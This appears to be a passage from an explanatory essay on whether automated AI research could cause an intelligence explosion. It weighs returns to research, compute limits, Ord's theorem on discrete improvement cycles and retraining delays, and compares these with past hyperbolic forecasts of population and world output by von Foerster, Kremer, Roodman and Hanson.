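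*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, as Thorstad reports. Hardware capacity kept doubling every two years, in line with Moore's law, only because the industry put vastly more labour and capital into research.

But falling research productivity only shows that β is above zero, which is already an assumption in Jones's equation. Doubling times shrink unless β is at least as large as λ, and for chips β seems to have been much smaller. Over 43 years, the industry had to increase its research effort about 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, to keep up a steady pace, while capacity doubled about 21 times. That gives an r of about 5. If chips had been able to do the research themselves, and nothing else had limited it, each doubling would have come sooner than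 the last even as ideas got harder to find.

AI software could have a much lower r than chips, and no value of r has to last. Thorstad's argument is stronger here. On his definition, the singularity hypothesis requires accelerating growth to continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs correspondingly strong evidence, and that its leading philosophical defenders haven't supplied it. Estimates of r from past progress can't show that good ideas will stay plentiful over the next several orders of magnitude.

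Thorstad also questions how gains in hardware relate to gains in intelligence. Anything that doubles every two years grows about 33-million-fold in fifty years. He argues that anyone who says machine intelligence has grown that much should explain what notion of intelligence makes the claim both true and useful to the argument. The efficiency model avoids this problem, but we can't use it to show that a vast number of researchers of human ability would produce something far beyond human ability.

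In November 2026 the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas examined whether ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports that they found progress accelerating but each unit of it requiring more resources than the one before. Using a model of self-improvement, they concluded that ideas are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely than if β were zero, but as with chips, the outcome depends on how β compares with λ.

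### Experiments need chips as well as researchers

The derivation of p treats labour as the only input to research. But AI researchers test ideas by training models, and however many researchers there are, they have to share the available chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments.

Suppose labour and experiments matter equally, so that doubling labour alone multiplies research effort by about 1.41, and doubling both doubles it. If the computing power for experiments is fixed, a growing AI workforce has only half its usual benefit, so doubling times shrink only if λ/2 is larger than β, which means that r has to exceed 2. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, r has to exceed 3. The figure of a third is based on spending. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company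 spends efficiently, each input's share of spending matches its importance to research, and they cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models.

Even this assumes that labour stays equally important however abundant it becomes. If testing each idea took a fixed amount of computing, extra researchers would soon have none left to test their ideas with, and the loop would stall. Economists would call labour and computing complements in this case. If researchers could instead make up for running fewer experiments by choosing them more carefully, the two would be substitutes, and the loop could continue.

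Whitfill and Wu tried to find out whether labour can substitute for computing in AI research by examining how AI companies' use of each varied with their relative prices. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, partly because nobody knows whether useful experiments have to get bigger as the largest models do. If small experiments are enough, more efficient algorithms also let researchers run more of them on the same chips. Eth and Davidson treated the cost of experiments as a serious obstacle, but thought automated researchers might find ways around it.

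Algorithmic progress may also depend on growing computing power. Gundlach and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that algorithmic progress in pretraining had been about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small scales. In the extreme case, a better algorithm helps only if there is enough training compute to exploit it, so if compute stayed fixed, even many excellent new algorithms would soon stop raising AI's capabilities.

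Cunningham and colleagues suggest in reply that companies may have found mostly improvements that work best at large scale because they were building ever larger models. If they couldn't get more chips, they would have more reason to look for other kinds of improvement. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, some earlier analyses used overly conservative estimates of software progress, and correcting these makes an explosion look more likely. But the same analyses also ignored innovations that work best at large scale, and accounting for those makes an explosion look less likely.

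### Feedback across several technologies

A shortage of chips matters less if AI also helps make chips or earns the money to buy them. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek generalise the single feedback loop to a network of technologies that improve one another.

Two technologies that speed up each other's improvement can have shrinking doubling times even if neither would alone. For example, a 1% rise in technology A or B might make its own improvement 0.7% faster and the other's 0.4% faster. Alone, each has a growth exponent of 0.7, so its doubling times get longer. If A and B rise together, the speed of each is proportional to A^0.7 times A^0.4, or A^1.1, so their doubling times shrink. For larger networks, as Cunningham and colleagues explain, Davidson and co-authors arrange these percentages in a matrix and calculate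 its dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole network amplifies its own growth. Doubling times shrink if the eigenvalue is above 1, and in the two-technology example it is 1.1.

Cunningham and colleagues apply the idea to AI companies. Better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more chips and data, which produce better AI. Such loops could push the total over the threshold even if software research alone fell short. But they run more slowly than software research, and the money and electricity they need may not keep up.

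### How strong the loop is now

Present-day AI helps human researchers rather than replacing them, so substituting CA for L overstates its contribution. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply r by two numbers that measure how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms become more efficient. If the product of all three exceeds 1, progress keeps accelerating even if the number of chips and staff stays fixed. When AI does all the research and its labour grows in proportion to efficiency, the two extra numbers multiply to 1, so the condition is again that r exceeds 1.

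They measure capability on the ECI scale. In past models, multiplying training compute by 2.7 came with a gain of about 6.5 ECI points, and they assume that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by 2.7 has the same effect. With r at 1, each extra point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores about one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

The actual effect seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain, spread over those 16 points, is only about 9% a point. They conclude that AI progress was not yet accelerating in a self-sustaining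 way.

This conclusion depends heavily on r. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, so 9% would be enough. But 9% is a generous estimate, because people tend to overrate their own productivity gains and faster engineers don't make experiments run faster.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, thinks the shortfall is much larger. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, while the main figures of Cunningham and colleagues imply less than twice as strong. Doubts about the fourfold productivity gain could account for the whole difference. If we keep their other numbers, Naam's range corresponds to a rise in research productivity of about 30% to 65% over those 16 ECI points. In a METR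 survey of technical workers, not only AI researchers, people reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A gain of that size over the same 16 points would leave the loop at about a seventh to a quarter of the strength it needs.

According to Smith's summary, Naam also argued that OpenAI's data show AI can automate only short stretches of research, that accelerating progress will take exponentially more computing power and money, and that there was no sign yet of faster progress. The last point was weaker by November, when METR reported an acceleration at Anthropic. Naam had acknowledged that the case might be wrong, noting that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

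Naam also expects diminishing returns, with each increase in capability speeding up research less than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues think the opposite has happened so far, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The benefit might keep growing for a while, because automating the last parts of research speeds it up much more than automating the first parts. If AI did half of all research work instantly, and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go twice as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times.

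By the same arithmetic, a few tasks that AI can't speed up much could slow overall progress. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at some parts of research than others, and therefore to cause growth spurts. If AI keeps making one stage of training cheaper but can't improve another, the second stage eventually accounts for nearly all the cost, and further gains in the first barely reduce the total. Some gains also have a small maximum. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can only become twice as efficient.

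### Whether a huge workforce can make up for falling returns

People who expect this speedup often reply that there would be a huge number of automated researchers. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that, given enough computing power, many copies of an automated researcher could run in parallel, working around the clock and much faster than people. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence for this scenario limited but the early signs suggestive. In a follow-up essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains.

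In Jones's equation, how much extra research labour speeds up progress depends on its exponent, λ. A million times as much labour makes progress about 4,000 times faster if λ is 0.6, but only about 63 times faster if λ is 0.3. If experiments counted for half of research effort, and the computing power for them stayed fixed, the 63-fold gain would shrink to about eightfold.

Using more chips to run a larger AI workforce increases k but leaves p unchanged, so it brings a singularity closer if r is above 1 but can't create one if r is below 1. Even with r below 1, progress could still be very fast for a long time. Suppose research suddenly becomes 63 times faster, with λ at 0.3 and β at 0.6, which makes r 0.5. Progress then slows with every doubling, but it doesn't fall back to its old pace until efficiency has risen a millionfold. If β is 0.4 instead, r is 0.75, and the old pace doesn't return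 until efficiency has risen by a factor of 10^18. Software would probably reach its limits well before that.

For this reason, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) combines r with the initial speed-up when AI takes over research, the diminishing returns to researchers working in parallel, and the distance to the limits of software efficiency. A large initial speed-up and distant limits could compress years of progress into a short period whether r was above or below 1, though delays in retraining each new system would slow progress.

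The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, argues that the quality of AI researchers will also change abruptly soon. Within a few years, AI went from failing at four-digit addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem, and Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics. In both fields, a system can check its answers, practise thousands of times and combine great persistence with ideas from many neighbouring fields. Patel adds that AI already works at about ten times human speed. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he expects superintelligence by 2030, though he accepts that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive.

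The comparison is less convincing for AI research that needs large experiments. A computer can check a proof with little computation, whereas testing a new way to train a large model may mean training one. Cunningham and colleagues think the easily checked work, such as optimising code and algorithms, could accelerate first. In their model, algorithmic efficiency can start to accelerate in a self-sustaining way while the broader abilities that matter to most of the economy do not.

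## Why the length of each improvement cycle matters

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, every improvement in AI speeds up research immediately. In practice, someone first has to build the improvement into a working system and deploy it. The main result of Ord's August 2026 paper is that singularities become much harder to reach once a model includes this time. All superexponential growth under the equation ends in a singularity, but when improvement happens in separate steps that each take time, growth can keep accelerating forever without one. Ord regards this as the default.

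### Finitely many steps

Ord compares self-improving AI to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are so short that a smooth curve describes the volume well enough, whereas the steps in AI development can last months or years.

Let A_n be the level of AI after n trips around the feedback loop. Then

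A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n),

where f(A) is the gain from one cycle that starts at level A. If every cycle takes three months, eight cycles fit into two years, and eight finite gains can't add up to infinity. It doesn't matter how steeply f rises. In continuous time, a growth rate of A^2 leads to a singularity, but a gain of A^2 per cycle produces only double-exponential growth. A gain of e^A produces a tower of exponentials that gets one level taller with each cycle, and even that is finite on every date.

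The time one cycle takes is its generation time. The term comes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, where it means the average time between one birth, infection or fission and those that follow from it. Doubling time is different, because it also depends on how much each cycle achieves:

doubling time = generation time / log2(level after the cycle / level before it).

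A one-second cycle that doubles A has the same doubling time as a two-second cycle that quadruples it.

Suppose A starts at 2, and each three-month cycle squares it.

| Cycle | A at the end | Doublings during the cycle | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 months |
| 2 | 16 | 2 | 1.5 months |
| 3 | 256 | 4 | 23 days |
| 4 | 65,536 | 8 | 11 days |
| 5 | 4.3 billion | 16 | 6 days |

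Every cycle lasts three months, but the first contains one doubling, the second two, and the third four, so the doubling time halves with every cycle. The sum of all the doubling times has no limit, because each cycle adds another three months. Adding up the last column, 3 months plus 1.5 plus 0.75 and so on, gives six months and might lead someone to predict a singularity then, but it counts only one doubling per cycle. After two years, A is a number with 78 digits, and growth continues.

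### The singularity theorem

Cycles don't all have to take the same time. If they get shorter, infinitely many of them might fit into a finite period. Ord's theorem gives the exact conditions for a singularity in a process made of separate steps. A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

- the generation times of all the cycles have a finite sum, and
- the gains from all the cycles add up to infinity.

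Ord calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher known for paradoxes about infinitely many steps, and the second the boundlessness condition.

If the generation times have a finite sum, infinitely many cycles finish by a definite date. If the gains also add up to infinity, A has passed every finite level by that date, which is a singularity. If the generation times have no finite sum, only finitely many cycles finish by any date, and each adds a finite amount, so A is always finite. If the gains don't add up to infinity, A stays below some finite level however many cycles finish.

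Ord gives an extreme example of growth that fails the first condition. The nth cycle takes 1/n years, and each cycle multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it rises to 2, then 8, then 2,048. After the fourth cycle, about 25 months in, it has 620 digits. But the cycle lengths form the harmonic series, whose sum is infinite, so there is no singularity.

Growth can also fail the second condition. Suppose A starts at 1, the first cycle takes a year and adds 1 to A, and each later cycle takes half as long and adds half as much as the one before. Infinitely many cycles then fit into two years, but A only approaches 3.

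Meeting one condition by a huge margin can't make up for missing the other. In another of Ord's examples, the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This meets both conditions, so there is a singularity, but a very slow one. A rises by 10 in about 9.6 years and by 100 in about 64 years, and becomes infinite after a little over a century.

A curve approaching a vertical asymptote gets steeper without limit. Its steepness is the improvement divided by the time it takes, and a continuous equation doesn't show which of the two is changing. If progress comes in separate cycles, the time per cycle has to shrink towards zero, while the improvement per cycle can stay the same or even get smaller. Growth towards a singularity therefore depends mostly on cycles getting shorter, and much less on how much each cycle adds.

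### Solomonoff's and Moravec's faster computers

Solomonoff's scenario, in which AIs double computer speed in two years, then one year, then half a year and so on, meets both conditions. Each doubling is one cycle, the cycles take four years in total, and speed grows without limit. Each cycle takes half as long as the one before because the AIs are running on computers that are twice as fast.

The original calculation, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and would halve every two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. Two continuous equations described how spending added artificial scientists, who in turn made computing cheaper. In these equations, the scientific community became infinitely large at a date that depended on spending. If each year's budget could buy,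 at the starting price, as much computing power as the whole human community had, this took less than five years. With a tenth of that budget it took about 11 years, and with a hundredth it took more than 21.

Solomonoff expected the equations to break down near the point where they reach infinity, because computing had kept getting cheaper only through radically new technologies, such as transistors and integrated circuits, and nobody could be sure of the next ones. He still thought a hundredfold increase within the 11 years was very likely.

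*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) assumes that computers produce knowledge and that knowledge improves computers. If computing power grows in proportion to knowledge, the growth is exponential. If computing power grows as the square of knowledge, because computers become both faster and more numerous, the equations produce a singularity.

The same difference appears when we count cycles. If the nth generation of machines works n times as fast as the first, its cycle takes 1/n as long, and the total time for all cycles is infinite, whereas a speedup of n^2 makes the total finite. Ord places the border between infinite and finite totals only slightly above n, at n log n log log n and so on, the same chain of logarithms that Moravec reached in 2003.

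### How short a cycle can get

The feedback loops in AI research vary widely in length. Ord estimates that it takes decades to design a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on chips, and months to design better pretraining. Redesigning a scaffold, the software around a model that organises its work and connects it to tools, can take seconds.

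The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes AI good at research. An agent that kept redesigning its own scaffold might improve for a while, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model stayed the same. Short loops therefore tend to fail the boundlessness condition. Loops that change the model or the chips can produce larger gains, but they take longer and so tend to fail the Zeno condition.

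AI could greatly shorten many of these loops, but Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the length of any of them could get arbitrarily close to zero. If cycles have a minimum length, there can't be a singularity. Growth eventually becomes exponential if each cycle multiplies A by the same factor, or linear if each cycle adds the same amount.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) finds a related limit on growth. Its model uses a "reproduction number", similar to an epidemic's, to compare how much an improvement in AI helps later research with how much harder further progress becomes. If this number is 1.5, a small extra gain can grow by at most 50% in the time an improvement takes to feed back into research. Shortening the development cycle raises this limit, while adding chips and researchers only brings growth closer to it.

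*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds a delay to the equation for AI that does AI research. With a returns ratio r of about 1.39 and an initial growth rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, the singularity comes after just under 17 months if improvements help immediately. If each improvement takes three months to reach the AI workforce, there is no singularity, but the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months.

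Any fixed delay, however short, provably removes the singularity. With a delay of one day, the logarithm of A would eventually double about every two days. So we learn very little about how fast AI could improve by proving that there is no singularity.

### Retraining from scratch

Developers have to train each new model from scratch, which is a reason to expect long cycles. Eth and Davidson considered this a major obstacle to runaway software progress, but argued that more efficient algorithms could make training runs progressively shorter.

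Tom Davidson examined this reply in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note from the research organisation Forethought. At the time, training a leading model took about three months. Davidson estimated, with wide uncertainty, that software efficiency would have to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubled. To double the pace of the whole cycle, developers would also have to halve the training time. They could do this with one more doubling of efficiency, by training an equally capable model with half the computing power instead of training a better one.

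The whole cycle therefore gets twice as fast after six doublings of efficiency rather than five. Each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last, instead of 13%, and acceleration takes roughly 20% longer. Retraining matters more if progress would otherwise accelerate quickly. If the pace would double after one doubling of efficiency without retraining, it would take two with retraining.

Davidson's second calculation shows a bigger delay, because it starts from the sudden arrival of fully automated research while training still takes 100 days. It splits computing power equally between finding better algorithms and continual retraining. In one version, where the pace of progress doubles after every three doublings of efficiency, software becomes infinitely good after about 5 months without retraining and 16 months with it. If the first training run takes 30 days instead of 100, the 16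 months falls to about 10. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under 10 months unless training runs get shorter beforehand or AI can improve a lot without retraining.

These results are consistent with Ord's theorem. In Davidson's first analysis, training time halves without end, which meets the Zeno condition. Ord expects it to reach a minimum. Under either view, progress could accelerate for a long time, and how long depends on where any minimum is. If training time halves once every six doublings of efficiency, cutting it from 100 days to 25 takes 12 doublings, or a 4,000-fold gain. Cutting it to one day takes about 40 doublings, or a trillionfold gain, and software might reach its limits before then.

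Davidson also assumes that using half as much computing power halves the training time. This requires developers to keep spreading the work across many chips. If they couldn't, retraining might slow an explosion much more.

### From one exponential to a faster one

Ord thinks it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through several phases. At first, people do the research and AI improves exponentially at human speed. As AI takes over more of the work, cycles get shorter and growth is superexponential. When the cycles approach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, AI approaches a ceiling and its progress levels off. That ceiling could come from the type of chip, the type of algorithm or a lack of training data, so it may be below the highest possible intelligence.

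During the superexponential phase, an equation with a singularity might fit the data very well. Suppose each cycle doubles A, the first takes 12 months, and each later cycle is 10% shorter than the one before until cycles reach a minimum of one month. For the first nine years, A exactly follows a curve that has a singularity in month 120. The cycles reach their minimum in month 110, and from then on A doubles once a month. In month 120, A is about 8.6 billion times its starting level, but still finite.

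Fast exponential growth could be dangerous even if the doubling time stayed constant and no singularity lay ahead. If progress ran steadily at ten times its earlier pace, a company three months behind the leader would be behind by what used to be two and a half years of progress, and society would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance.

### Overlapping cycles

The theorem doesn't determine how short cycles can become in practice. Past generation times can't establish whether all future ones have a finite sum, but they can show whether cycles are getting shorter and which stages slow them down. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning.

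Another open question is how well the theorem describes a company that works on many improvements at once. New algorithms, models and tools arrive at different times, so progress may look smooth even if each project takes months. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) derives a continuous growth equation from separate update cycles by letting the time between updates shrink to zero. Overlapping projects make updates more frequent, but they don't shorten the time it takes for one improvement to contribute to another. If ten teams each take ten months to build a model and start a month apart, a new model arrives every month, but each team began with the AI that existed ten months earlier.

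If every improvement takes at least some fixed time to start speeding up research, overlap can't restore the singularity. Research during that time depends only on systems that already existed at its start, so it can't become infinitely fast. But Li and colleagues note that their result on delays doesn't cover systems that also have immediate feedback. For example, more efficient code for running AI researchers could help almost at once, while the next model is still in training.

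Li and colleagues also study a model in which improvements arrive at random and take effect immediately. The average wait for the next improvement shrinks as A grows, and there is a singularity whenever r is above 1, just as in the continuous equation. With the same illustrative values as before, the singularity has a 90% chance of falling between 15.5 and 17.9 months if each improvement raises A by 1%, and between 9.7 and 31.9 months if each improvement doubles A. Separate steps make the date less certain, but they don't prevent the singularity, because there is no minimum wait between them.

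Some improvements in AI research work immediately, while others have to wait for a new model or chip. A continuous equation can describe this mixture well as long as A takes much longer to double than the slow improvements take to arrive. If training runs take three months, the equation would start to become inaccurate when A's doubling time fell to a few months, unless the immediate improvements were enough to sustain the acceleration.

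## Earlier forecasts of infinite growth by a given year

People were fitting hyperbolas to growth data long before anyone measured AI. On 4 November 1960, *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois. They wrote that the human population would approach infinity on that day if it kept growing as it had for two millennia. About 8.3 billion people were alive when the date passed last month.

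### The doomsday equation

In most animal populations, crowding slows growth because individuals compete for food and space. The three authors reasoned that because people can communicate and cooperate, a larger human population might be better at overcoming the hazards of nature. They therefore let the growth rate rise with population size, which gives the equation dN/dt = kN^p, where N is the population and the exponent p is estimated from the data.

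They collected 24 published estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 - t)^0.99,

where t is the year. The power of 0.99 corresponds to a growth exponent p of about 2.01, so the percentage growth rate was almost exactly proportional to population. Each doubling takes about half of the time left before the singularity. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

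The exact day was a joke. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs 2026), the population biologist Joel Cohen explains that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the original paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

Even that margin was too small, although the paper gave a reason for confidence. It calculated how well earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the population data of their own times. Charlemagne would have come within 300 years of it, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. The paper estimated that its own forecast would come within about ten years, because it extrapolated only 4% beyond the end of a record of nearly 2,000 years.

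The remaining 66 years would lengthen the record by only 4%. On the fitted curve, population had doubled about five times since the record began, and it would have to double infinitely many times in those 66 years.

The early data were also poor. The curve puts the population at the start of the record at about 95 million, whereas modern estimates usually lie between 170 and 300 million. Extended far enough back, it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. The paper itself points this out.

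### How the forecast fared

The table compares the formula's value at the middle of each year with the actual population. Most of the historical figures come from Our World in Data's *Two centuries of rapid global population growth will come to an end* (2023). The 2025 figure is the World Bank's, from FRED's *Population, Total for World*, and the 2026 figure is a United Nations projection from Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

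| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 1805 | 0.85 | 1.0 |
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2022 | 42 | 8.0 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.3 |

For about three decades after 1960, the formula's population predictions were slightly too low. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds that population was still above the predicted level in 1994, halfway between the paper's publication and its predicted doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed, thinks the formula began to falter in about 1993.

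This success is less impressive than it looks. An ordinary exponential that started at 3 billion in 1960 and grew by 2% a year, close to the actual rate in the early 1960s, would have reached about 5.8 billion in 1993, compared with an actual population of about 5.6 billion. Population had less than doubled since 1960, and over such a short range the hyperbola and the exponential gave similar forecasts.

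Population growth rates showed the problem much earlier. Growth peaked at 2.3% in 1963 according to Our World in Data, or at 2.1% in 1968 according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020). On either date, population was growing faster than the formula implied and moving further above the curve. By 1980 the formula implied growth of 2.1% a year, but the actual rate had fallen to about 1.8%. Population still stayed above the curve for more than another decade, so anyone who checked only the total would have thought the formula was working long after growth had stopped accelerating.

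Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that under the formula, population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. The United Nations projects growth of 0.83% for 2026, a rate at which population would take more than 80 years to double.

### Births stopped rising with resources

Under the formula, a larger and more capable population would keep growing faster. For a long time, better farming and medicine did help more children survive. But as countries grew richer, parents began to have fewer children, and population growth slowed even though food and income per person rose. Demographers call the shift from high death and birth rates to low ones the demographic transition.

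According to Our World in Data, world population grew by only about 0.04% a year until 1700, because very high child mortality cancelled out most of the effect of high birth rates. Then mortality fell while birth rates stayed high, and growth accelerated sharply. Von Foerster and colleagues made their forecast during this period of fastest growth, before the fertility rate halved.

Our World in Data adds that demographers expected the slowdown. Many countries had already gone through the demographic transition, and their growth had slowed. This did not show in the world total because other countries were still growing fast. Looking at growth in each country would have been more informative than fitting a better curve to the world total.

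Von Foerster and his coauthors ended their paper by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. In 1960 this would have meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family, and they mentioned legislation and heavier taxes on large families as possible means. Cohen's criticism that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children" is true of the equation but not of the whole paper. Shendruk notes that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. Much of the proposed reduction has therefore happened, though mostly through parents' own choices.

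Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the doomsday paper with von Foerster, who had meant it partly as a tongue-in-cheek demonstration that a model with fixed rules was hopeless for such a system. On this reading, the failed date supports the paper's larger point. The formula's forecast was conditional, and the condition stopped holding within a few years.

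### More people, more ideas

In "Population Growth and Technological Change: One Million B.C. to 1990" (1993), the economist Michael Kremer combined two assumptions to explain more fully why population growth had accelerated for so long.

The first comes from Thomas Malthus. For most of history, technology limited how many people the land could feed. When someone found a better way to grow food, population rose until most people again lived near subsistence, so in the simplest case population was proportional to the level of technology.

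The second assumption is that each person has some chance of coming up with a useful idea, which everyone can then use. Twice as many people therefore have twice as many ideas, and technology improves at twice the percentage rate. Since population follows technology, its percentage growth rate is proportional to its size. This gives dN/dt = kN^2, an equation with almost the same exponent that von Foerster and colleagues found by fitting a curve.

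Kremer tested the idea on population estimates going back a million years and found that growth rates had risen roughly in proportion to population. He also compared human populations that rising seas had separated when the last ice age ended, a test that didn't depend on the shape of one curve. If more people produce more ideas, the larger populations should have advanced faster. By about 1500, the combined population of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. Kremer's theory predicts this order, although with so few cases, other differences between these places could explain it.

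The assumption that people were equally inventive everywhere is harder to defend. Classical Greece, Song-dynasty China, Renaissance Italy and industrial England produced far more than their share of inventions, so a feedback loop that holds on average over millennia can still predict any particular century poorly.

Kremer's theory also explains why the demographic transition mattered so much. Before it, people produced ideas, and ideas allowed more people to live. The transition ended this feedback because the wealth from new ideas went into higher living standards instead of larger families. Kremer allowed for this by letting population growth fall once incomes were high enough, which removes the singularity.

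Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses the same change to explain why world output has grown much faster in recent centuries than in earlier millennia, yet output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years. Growth could accelerate as long as more output led to more people. Once that link ended, the number of researchers no longer rose automatically with output, and progress became closer to exponential.

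### Roodman's forecast of 2047

Population growth slowed, but output per person kept rising, so a hyperbola might still fit total output. In 2020 David Roodman, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, fitted one to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Roodman chose output because it seemed a better indicator of the capacity to innovate than population was.

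The output series runs from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and rises from $1.6 billion to $73.6 trillion in 1990 dollars. The starting figure is an estimated 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 each. Most people lived close to subsistence before 1800, so the output figures for that period largely restate the population estimates. The population and output records therefore provide less independent evidence than they seem to.

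Earlier fits had treated history as a smooth curve with errors around it. Roodman used a stochastic model, in which random events such as plagues and inventions affect everything that comes later. The model allows growth to accelerate as output rises but doesn't require it to. After estimating it from the historical data, he simulated 10,000 histories starting in 10,000 BCE and 10,000 futures starting in 2019.

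In Roodman's model, chance strongly affected when output reached infinity. In a sample of 20 simulated histories, one reached it by 3000 BCE, while others had not by 5000 CE. The median date was 1527 for histories starting in 10,000 BCE, and 2047 for those starting from actual output in 2019, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinity merely possible, but the fitted model made it practically certain.

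The range of 16 years accounts for chance and imprecise estimates, but assumes that the model has the right form. Roodman tested that assumption by fitting the model to the data up to each point in turn and checking how well it predicted the next one. Output was at the 95th percentile of the predictions in 1820, and above the 90th in 1870 and 1913. All four observations since 1990 have been at low percentiles. The model therefore underestimated growth during the Industrial Revolution and has overestimated recent growth. The recent errors matter more for the forecast date, because they suggest that the acceleration had already weakened.

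Roodman doesn't expect infinite output in 2047. One reason is that innovations take time to adopt, so growth comes in separate steps, as in Ord's model. In Roodman's example, an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology produces one unit of output. Reinvestment doubles all four inputs in the first generation. Doubling the first three doubles output, and better technology doubles it again, to 4. In the next generation the inputs triple and output rises to 36. Two more generations under the same rule would take output to 1,764 and then to about 3.3 million, which is still finite.

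Running out of natural resources could also stop the explosion. When Roodman added resources to the model and let production use them up, output shot up and then collapsed. Roodman therefore interprets the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run, and could spike or plunge. If the historical growth pattern continued, some kind of economic explosion would follow, most plausibly through AI.

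Roodman also quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who argue that a mathematical singularity foreshadows an abrupt "change of regime". The population record shows that this interpretation predicts little. Population growth did change regime, but the change was a slowdown, and it came about 60 years before the asymptote.

### Separate exponentials

In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson fitted a different model to two million years of output data. Roodman credits him with being the first to study output, rather than population, over such a long period. Hanson found that three exponentials, each gradually giving way to the next, fitted the data well. They corresponded to hunting, farming and industry. Output doubled roughly every 250,000 years under hunting, roughly every 1,000 years under farming, and within about 15 years under industry.

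In Roodman's hyperbola, the agricultural and industrial revolutions are small deviations from one long acceleration, whereas in Hanson's model they account for nearly all the acceleration, and the growth rate between them is steady. The large errors that Roodman found in the nineteenth century favour Hanson's model on this point, as does the steadiness of recent growth. But the early data are too rough to show whether the growth rate was constant within the farming era.

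Hanson's model has no singularity, because it ends with an ordinary exponential, but it does allow for another jump in the growth rate. Each era had raised output by a factor of at least a few hundred, and each had grown about a hundred times faster than the last. Hanson thought this weakly suggested that a new era might begin within a century, with a doubling time measured in days. The evidence is weak because three eras provide only two transitions to generalise from.

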